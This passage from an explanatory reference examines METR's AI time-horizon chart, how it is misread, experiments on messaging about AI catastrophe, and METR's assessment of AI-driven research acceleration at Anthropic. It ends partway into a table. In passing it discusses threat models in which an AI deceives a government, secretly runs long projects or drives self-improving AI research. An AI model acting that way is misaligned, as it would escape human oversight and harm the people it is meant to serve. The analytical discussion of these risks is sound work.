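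Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time tasks take humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, although each step is a tenfold increase and looks the same size on METR's chart. Lee gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes and that of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as 40 minutes, so most of the increase falls in the range where difficulty hardly changed.

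Nguyen and Fithian also fitted each curve to some of the tasks and compared the predictions for the rest. The flexible curve predicted better than METR's on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were almost identical.

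As Nguyen and Fithian say, these results don't undermine the exponential trend. They also found that METR's published horizons closely match a general score of software ability that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans, so the chart may rank models well even where its hours and minutes are misleading.

The finding matters most for future versions of the chart. The analysed task suite ends at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length beyond that. If difficulty levels off again between a week and a month, horizons could rise sharply without much gain in ability, and if it climbs steeply there, they could stall while models are still improving.

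### How firm the doubling time is

METR treats each human time as exact, even when only a few people succeeded at the task or an expert supplied the figure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and the trend.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that someone gives up on after five hours probably takes longer than five hours. If METR's testers were consistently slower or faster than typical programmers by as much as they differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

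A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. At the current pace, an error that large would change when the time horizon reaches one month by only about four months, earlier or later.

The check could not rule out errors that grow with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best programmers. Suppose the horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If ordinary programmers would need 32 hours for the "16-hour" tasks, the horizon really doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

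Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks had no human timings, so if METR's estimates for them were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

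## How capability charts are read and misread

METR introduced the time-horizon chart in its 2025 post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which said that AI was clearly improving very fast "in some sense", but that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact. A year later, investors were using the chart to judge whether the AI boom would last.

### From a research post to the stock market

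By spring 2026 the chart was famous enough for the New York Times to profile METR, then a group of about 30 people. The profile, which The Indian Express reprinted, compares the chart with Moore's law and with the analyst Mary Meeker's slides, which moved markets during the internet boom. OpenAI and Anthropic competed for the longest time horizon. The article half-jokingly suggests that the chart was supporting the global stock market.

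Optimists cited it as proof that AGI was close, while people worried about AI cited it as proof of approaching disaster. Sceptics preferred a different METR study, a randomised trial which found that AI tools made software developers 19% slower, although the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR later estimated that the tools had probably begun to speed developers up, by about 20%.

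In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The article described Anthropic employees' reactions to the result for Claude Opus 4.5, including a safety researcher who announced a change of research direction because of it. Thomas Kwa of METR told the magazine that hype would strip out the caveats whatever METR did. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommends the article as "particularly nuanced".

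Kwa's pessimism was justified even for that article. AInauten's news summary, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, describes the chart as a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve. METR's chart has no bars, and its axis shows hours of human work. MIT Technology Review also covered the new version that METR released in November and, according to Newsroom America, again said that people had often misinterpreted the original.

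### What the hours mean

METR's website answers the most common misreadings directly. The table applies those answers to a model with a time horizon of 16 hours.

| Misreading | What METR's result means |
|---|---|
| The AI can work alone for 16 hours | A human expert would need about 16 hours for a task of that difficulty; the AI is usually much faster |
| It can do any job that takes a person 16 hours | METR tested it almost entirely on self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks |
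| An employer can depend on it for such work | METR predicts that it will fail half the time |
| It is more dangerous than a model with an 8-hour horizon | It succeeds at harder tasks; METR's chart does not cover what it would do with that ability |

The first mistake is easy to make because AI companies publish another figure in the same unit. In late 2025 Anthropic said that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, released around then, was under five hours. Both can be right, because Anthropic was describing how long the AI kept working and METR was estimating how hard a task it could finish. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

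Email illustrates the second mistake. Most emails take less than an hour to write, so an AI that could do any one-hour task would already be writing most email. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, explains that this hadn't happened because AI lacked information the sender had, such as what was said in an earlier conversation or how they felt about a job offer. Ho also cites Tamay Besiroglu's point that if someone had measured time horizons on chess instead of software, computers of the early 1990s would have appeared able to do tasks lasting hours or days.

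Even careful writers make the third mistake. The New York Times profile describes the line as the length of task an AI could complete "reliably", but the line marks the length at which an AI has an even chance of success. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) states the 50% condition correctly, but four sentences later says that an AI "could do 17 hours of human work".

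A 50% success rate can still be valuable if someone checks the results. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes one. The person always spends an hour checking and, in half of cases, another ten doing the task, for an average of six hours. If checking takes five hours, the average is ten and the AI saves no time. The same point on the chart can therefore mean a large time saving for a programmer with automatic tests and none for someone whose work is hard to check.

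### From the line to a claim about risk

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and calls this "suggestive" of a median of three years to AGI. Its author expected growth to slow once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly, but others infer catastrophe directly from the trend line.

A reader who predicts a catastrophe from METR's trend chart has to assume that the trend will continue, that success on METR's tasks carries over to real software work, and that skill at software carries over to whatever a catastrophe would require, such as running AI research without people or deceiving a government. The reader must also assume that an AI with those skills would use them against people, or that someone would direct it to, and that nobody would stop it in time.

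The chart is good evidence of the past trend, some evidence that the trend will last a little longer, and weak evidence that the skills carry over. It provides no evidence about an AI's goals or people's ability to stop it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) evaluated whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. METR stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment, meaning roughly whether its goals are the ones its makers intended.

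An AI that loses track of a one-hour project can't secretly run a year-long one, whatever its goals, so low capability is reassuring. That reassurance weakens as AIs become able to complete longer tasks, and people then need some other reason to think they are safe. High capability alone doesn't show that an AI is dangerous, and people may have other evidence that it is safe, but a capability chart doesn't include that evidence.

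METR's own researchers, who know the chart best, disagreed about the most discussed route to danger, an intelligence explosion in which AI systems build ever better successors. When The New York Times asked them how likely one was to start in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

### The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Alarmed posts spread on X. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a reputation for caution, worried that the model had "broken" the graph and that people could no longer measure the limits of AI. Another user joked that horizons would reach 580 times the age of the universe. Starting from 16 hours, that would take about 52 doublings, or a little over 17 years at one doubling every four months.

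In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus pointed out that the result was for 50% success on software tasks, and that Mythos would still fail many of METR's tasks if the required success rate were 80% or 95%. He attributed much of the recent progress to conventional software built around the models, such as tools that run and check code, and doubted that this would help as much where answers are harder to verify. He also compared the extrapolations to predicting a "trillion pound baby" by assuming that a baby that doubles its weight in four months will keep doing so until it leaves for college.

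Marcus was right about what the result covered. METR's November tests, in which models did much worse at work that needs judgement, also fit his view that progress would be fastest where a computer can check the answer. But he was too quick to call the broken graph a red herring. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours meant that the graph had become less useful for tracking how fast AI is improving. That was no reason to panic, though, because a test that has become too easy for a model can't show whether the model exceeds the test's limit by a little or a lot.

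The baby comparison shows that some exponential trends end, which few people would dispute. But nobody knows roughly when the AI trend will slow, as we do with babies' growth. Six months later, METR had longer tasks, and the trend had not slowed.

### Real work inside AI companies

The most serious challenge to the chart comes from data on how AI companies use their own models. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam compared projections from METR's data with real research at OpenAI, where the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes. He argued that the 33-fold gap between them was growing, because the horizon at OpenAI had risen far more slowly between June and October than any of the projections. He put the original *AI 2027* projection at more than 100 times the OpenAI figure.

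Naam's comparison counts more against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements. He estimated current models' horizons from their scores on a different index. His factor of 33 for OpenAI implies a projected horizon of almost nine hours, whereas the longest 80% horizon METR had measured with its old tasks was four hours.

If real work is harder by a constant factor, the gap delays the trend without changing its pace. Kwa predicted in a 2025 comment on Ho's article that more realistic tasks would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates". A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace. Naam accepts that exponential growth can close such gaps, so his most important claim is that the gap is widening.

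Whether it is widening depends heavily on the success rate. The following estimates come from drawing METR's curve through the success rates OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

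(The calculation treats each range as a single length, and the 80% figures lie far outside the ranges OpenAI reported, so they are very rough.)

At a 50% success rate, performance on real work was improving almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, but from a much lower level. At 80%, it hardly improved, as Naam says. Extending the two trends to a month of work gives 2029 at 50% and about 2041 at 80%. Neither date is very reliable, but someone could draw either line from the same data and call it the real-world trend.

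Such data may also show slow improvement even if the AI is getting better quickly, because OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and people who find that an agent handles easy jobs well start giving it harder ones. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the data, mentions OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. METR's chart avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same for every model, but it is less realistic.

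AI can be important inside these companies even though Naam's figures are low. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. An agent that often fails is still very useful to people who can check and repeat its work. Naam has shown that METR's hours do not describe unsupervised research at OpenAI. Whether progress is slower than METR's trend will remain uncertain until someone tracks performance on a fixed set of real tasks for longer.

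### How people read growth and logarithmic axes

Steady gains flatten out on a logarithmic axis, while METR's data curve sharply upwards on an ordinary one. One reader who commented on Marcus's post had this backwards, complaining that "linear progress on a log scale looks exponential" and that an ordinary axis would show steady, incremental gains. The table shows where some of the models would appear on charts 20 centimetres tall that end at 16 hours, with the logarithmic axis starting at 30 seconds. Most of the horizons come from Lee's list.

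| Model | Time horizon | Height, ordinary axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 0.1 cm | 5.5 cm |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 0.8 cm | 11.6 cm |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2.9 cm | 14.8 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 15 cm | 19.2 cm |

A linear axis squeezes everything before 2025 into the bottom of the chart and makes the latest models look like a sudden jump, though METR's estimates of their horizons are the least precise. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, would stretch from 6 centimetres up the axis to more than 80. A logarithmic axis shows the trend properly but makes a fivefold uncertainty look small.

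People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth on either kind of display. In experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, described as yearly readings of a pollution index, and asked for the value five years later. The correct answer is about 22,000. It was common for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

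During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams tested how the choice of axis affects readers. Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of deaths from the disease, half of them with a linear axis and half with a logarithmic one. When asked a basic question comparing the deaths in two weeks, 84% of those who saw the linear graph answered correctly. Only 41% of those who saw the logarithmic graph did, though they were no less confident. William Ryan and Ellen Evers found that people who saw logarithmic graphs thought the disease less dangerous and were less willing to support measures against it. But Semra Sevi and colleagues found no effect on Canadians' support for confinement, so the axis affects understanding more consistently than opinion.

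Scientists can misread logarithmic graphs too. Duncan Menge and colleagues surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, and 623 completed the survey. On the main measure, 93% read graphs with ordinary axes correctly, compared with 56% for graphs with two logarithmic axes. METR's chart has only one logarithmic axis, which probably makes it easier to read.

These results suggest that METR's usual chart makes newcomers underestimate how much AI has improved, but not that they underestimate how much it will improve. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, a low guess was a mistake because the series was supposed to continue, but a person who expects AI progress to slow down may be right. Marcus's critics and his targets can each accuse the other of misunderstanding exponentials, either by failing to grasp how fast doubling adds up or by assuming it never stops.

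Some design choices help. Ryan and Evers found that teaching people about the two axes reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it, and they recommend showing both graphs together with a guide to reading them. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people underestimated the spread of a disease less when they were given its doubling time instead of its growth rate. METR already reports doubling times. It could also include the success rate in the axis label, for example "length of task the AI fails half the time", since a screenshot of the chart is more likely to include the label than an answer on a website. But labels may only help so much, since people panicked in May even though the warning about 16 hours was on the chart.

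### Charts without hours

Cotra calls human working time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, doesn't use working time, so its scores are less intuitive. It combines results from many tests into a single number, using a statistical model that estimates how hard each test is and how capable each AI is. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

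Readers are unlikely to mistake a score of 150 on the index for a claim that a model can work alone for 150 hours, and the index covers more than software. These features made it useful in May, when Marcus cited a graph by Naam that showed Mythos not far off the existing trend. The index and the time-horizon chart agree better than that exchange suggests. According to Naam, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI has recently measured growth of 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. OpenAI's own version of the index shows 16.4 points a year, or a doubling every 3.7 months.

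A number without a unit is hard to interpret without explanation. In November METR reported that Anthropic's internal index was rising about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast about AI that improves itself, Rodriguez admitted to finding "twice as fast" hard to grasp and explained it with examples instead. Between late 2023 and late 2025, Claude went from being a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo to building an entire app, and a year later AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Listeners will remember these examples, but they can't check whether the second step is as large as the first, and the examples leave out the range.

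Whether a chart shows any progress at all can depend on the measure it uses. In November 2026 OpenAI published the *perplexity* of its models, a measure of how well they predict text after the first stage of training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Zvi attributes nearly all the improvement to later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure.

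METR then redrew OpenAI's data in a report about a recent acceleration. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) called the main plot "clickbaity" and warned that many people would not read past it. gw thought OpenAI had probably just fixed two years of problems with its early-stage training all at once, and that METR should have mentioned this ordinary explanation.

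## What experiments show about messages on AI catastrophe

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

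Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A 0.25-point rise is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by a point. The third study also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but it was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests.

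The results for immediate harms were mixed. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the larger third study, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. People who had read about extinction still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

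Headlines like these probably don't make readers care much less about bias or deepfakes, at least straight away. But survey participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Warnings of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't test for this.

### Fear and hope

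A master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. All three explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe if bad actors misuse them or people lose control of them. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Of the people who read the fearful article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". Readers found the fearful article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect.

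All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, perhaps because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. But the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hope wins more support for regulation than fear does. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Frightened readers were more likely to favour the pause, and hopeful readers were less likely to.

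The student wrote only one article for each emotion, so another fearful article might have done better or worse. The student also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely.

### Stories and arguments

The Oxford articles described the danger in general terms. A story about a particular person may be more effective, according to *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a summary of an honours thesis by Tabi Ward. In that study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short text about one AI risk, such as a harmful chatbot or a biased facial recognition system. Each text either followed an individual victim or gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Both raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

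Most of Ward's stories came from news reports, but the most compelling one was a hypothetical story about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. This result is encouraging for people who write scenarios, although a single poisoning is much easier to picture than the end of humanity.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that asks people about their lives, then helps them write a story about how some future event would affect them. The two experiments concerned cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 people), not AI risk. Some participants read an expert's story instead, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

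| Effect of the personalised story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The system made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed views on satellite policy much more. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this larger shift because satellite security divides people less. They had also replaced the policy questions between the two experiments, partly because answers to the first set had barely changed, so the new questions may explain some of the difference.

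*Effective AI Outreach*, a small pilot study by Wilson, comes closest to comparing formats for messages about AI risk itself. In it, 100 Americans each read one of four texts: statements by worried experts, an explanation of how an AI might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy with an eight-year-old in business, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. After the story, 68% said they were moderately or much more concerned, compared with 40–52% after the other texts.

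With about 25 people per text, these differences could easily be chance (p = 0.18). If the true differences were as large as the ones in the sample, Wilson would have needed a little over 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting them. People also spent about four minutes on the story survey and a minute and a half on the experts' statements, so the story may have done better because it was longer. Every group read a text, so the study can't show how much any text changed people's views.

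### How closely the messages match the four formats

Few of these messages look much like the forecasts that specialists publish.

| Message | Nearest format | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines about extinction | None | Closest to a one-sentence warning |
| Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles | Scenario | They explain how a catastrophe could happen, without a dated sequence of events |
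| Stories about one victim | Scenario | Mostly about harms that have already happened |
| Personalised stories | Scenario | Not about AI risk, and the reader helps to write them |
| Story of gradual loss of control | Scenario | Takes minutes to read, while *AI 2027* runs to dozens of pages |
| Experts' statements | Probability of catastrophe | They establish that experts are worried, but a p(doom) also says how worried |
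| Statistics about victims | Probability of catastrophe | They describe the size of a harm, not its likelihood |

Menon and Zhang's experiment is the most relevant to timelines because it gave readers a specific year, though for job losses rather than catastrophe. None of these experiments used a chart of AI capabilities, and the research on logarithmic axes mostly used graphs of COVID-19 deaths.

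### From belief to action

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a poll of 2,444 American adults that asked about belief and worry separately. It estimated that 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in daily life.

Wilson argues that at least 22% of people should then be very worried, and takes the gap as a sign that the public doesn't appreciate what it believes. Other possible explanations are that 50 years is a long time, that most people can't do much about the risk, and that some people would call a 5% chance of extinction "moderately likely".

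Support for policy doesn't depend on daily worry either. In the same poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 51% supported a pause on some research. The Oxford experiment reused these questions. Its three articles may have had similar effects on support for regulation partly because so many people already favoured it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

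Trippenbach and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from their data when they say that campaigners cannot effectively engage the public on existential risk. Their method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if every message works. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because headlines about extinction can convince people that AI is more dangerous while a message about jobs does more to make them want to act. Whether they would act is uncertain, since people don't always do what they say they would in surveys. In the same team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

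There is much less evidence about officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) includes an experiment in which a prompt about children who will be alive in 2100 had no significant effect on elected local officials (p = 0.127). The prompt was a mild reminder of the long term rather than a warning of catastrophe, and local officials have little power over the largest AI companies. There appears to be no similar experiment on national legislators.

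### Reasons for caution

Several studies questioned people before and after a message but had no comparison group. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views of it, and found little effect. To check that a text could change views in one sitting, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of three published articles on catastrophic AI risks and analysed responses from the 97 who passed a reading test.

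Those readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The readers also lost confidence in safety testing, where the ratio was 37. The data were inconclusive on whether they changed their views about people losing control of AI.

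The finding on society is the more reliable of the two because people answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions each time. If the later questions were about things that are harder to test for, confidence would appear to fall even among people who had read nothing. Comparing the Doomsday readers with the study's other groups, who read neutral articles and answered the same questions, would remove this problem.

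The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covered 89 people who heard Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction, and then heard the host raise counterarguments in a discussion. It had no comparison group. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

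Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects among people who knew less about the subject, though not in every comparison. If such people are easier to persuade, the headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested in early 2024 might have less effect now that far more people have heard that AI could cause human extinction.

Participants may also give the answers they think the researcher wants (a *demand effect*). Someone who has just listened to an hour of warnings and then sees the same questions again can guess what the organisers hope for. Wilson's survey made this worse by offering three degrees of "more concerned" and only one option for "less concerned". Small changes in wording can reduce the effect. Elsey and Moss told people that "some" technology leaders had called for a pause and that others disagreed, and found 51% support. A YouGov poll had found 58–61%, and one version of it mentioned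 more than 1,000 signatories.

Nearly all of these studies measured views within minutes of the message, so they can't show whether the effects last a month. Most participants also heard only one side, whereas people who read outside a survey that AI might kill everyone will often soon hear the claim dismissed as marketing.

People who want the public to worry more about AI produced much of this research. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, Wilson hopes to build a mass movement, and Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise voters. Lightspeed Grants, which supported the Oxford experiment, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported the survey of local officials, both fund work on existential risk. These ties don't prove bias, and the experiment in the officials' survey reported a null result. But evidence that a warning is effective is more convincing when it comes from people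 with no stake in the warning. The Doomsday test, which received money from the American and South Korean governments, is one of the few studies by such people.

### A direct comparison of the formats

No known experiment has randomly assigned people to see a date, a probability, a scenario or a chart based on the same forecast. So if a scenario frightens people more than a percentage does, we can't tell whether that is because it is a story or because it describes a worse future.

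A researcher could start with one complete forecast, such as that of the hypothetical forecaster at the start of this reference, who thought year 2 the most likely year for AGI. Four groups would each get the forecast in a different format, and a fifth would read a neutral article about AI. Half of each group would also read a short, plain statement of the whole forecast, including its dates and probabilities.

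The extra statement matters because each format leaves out some information. If scenario readers are more worried than chart readers only among those who didn't see the statement, the difference comes from missing information, and forecasters could remove it by adding a paragraph. If the difference is just as large among people who saw the statement, the format itself is responsible.

Each format would need several versions by different writers, so that the result didn't depend on one gripping story or ugly chart. Sceptics should help write these versions. All the texts should take about the same time to read, so the scenarios tested would have to be much shorter than the published ones.

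The first outcome to measure is comprehension, which these studies mostly neglect. Participants would say what they think the forecaster believes.

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is AGI to arrive in year 2? | 20% |
| How likely is AGI to arrive after year 4 or never? | 42% |
| If AGI arrives, how likely is a catastrophe? | 20% |
| How likely is a catastrophe overall? | 18% |

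"The text doesn't say" should also be an option, since it is the right answer for many people who saw only one format. Researchers should keep participants who answer incorrectly. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed their reading test, which removed about 16% of those who had read about language models but only 5% of those who had read about recommendation systems. If scenarios are harder to follow than dates, excluding confused readers would mean the groups were no longer comparable.

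Participants would then give their own probability of catastrophe, say how much they worry about it, and rate the forecaster's credibility. Questions on policy should mention drawbacks, such as slower medical research during a pause, so that participants have to accept a trade-off when they agree. To measure behaviour, the researchers could let people donate part of their payment to a group that campaigns for AI regulation or one that campaigns against it.

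A month later, everyone would answer the same questions again. Half would first read a sceptic's reply, to test which formats' effects persist after a rebuttal. The follow-up should also ask what people remember, because they may recall "year 2" but forget that the forecaster gave it only a 20% chance.

The differences between formats will probably be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between two formats, a study would need about 1,570 people per format, or 7,850 in all. If a third of participants didn't respond to the follow-up, the study would have to start with nearly 12,000 people, not many more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

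There are too few legislators for an experiment of that size, but researchers could still test whether legislators understand the formats. About 20 per format would be enough to detect a gap in understanding as large as the one Romano and colleagues found between linear and logarithmic graphs.

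## How an estimate passes from measurement to forecast to headline

On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it used to. News sites in several countries reported the estimate within a day. By 10 November the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that can take over AI research from people, to 2027. METR had attached a wide range and several warnings to its estimate, but not all of them appeared in the forecasts and headlines.

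### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models. The report's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the company had made about two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

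The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the noise in one way of analysing the scores. Other ways give values from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

| Calculation | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
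| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic may have understated the scores of its older models, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project share the overall judgement, which applies only to well-specified tasks.

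METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, without measuring it, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

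### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

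Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That worry is sensible if the pace is dangerous, but the redactions still leave outsiders unable to tell whether the hidden evidence is stronger than the public chart. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi interprets METR as implying that it is. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

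METR's possible conflicts of interest matter to readers who have to trust its judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

An estimate can also lose its uncertainty before a company publishes it. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with all this, but most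 readers would have pictured a number well below two.

The difference matters because a doubling is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

### From a rate to a date

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two main figures to estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This is roughly the result if AI caused 80% of an increase of 0.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They then used several methods to convert the new pace into a date for a SAR.

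| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
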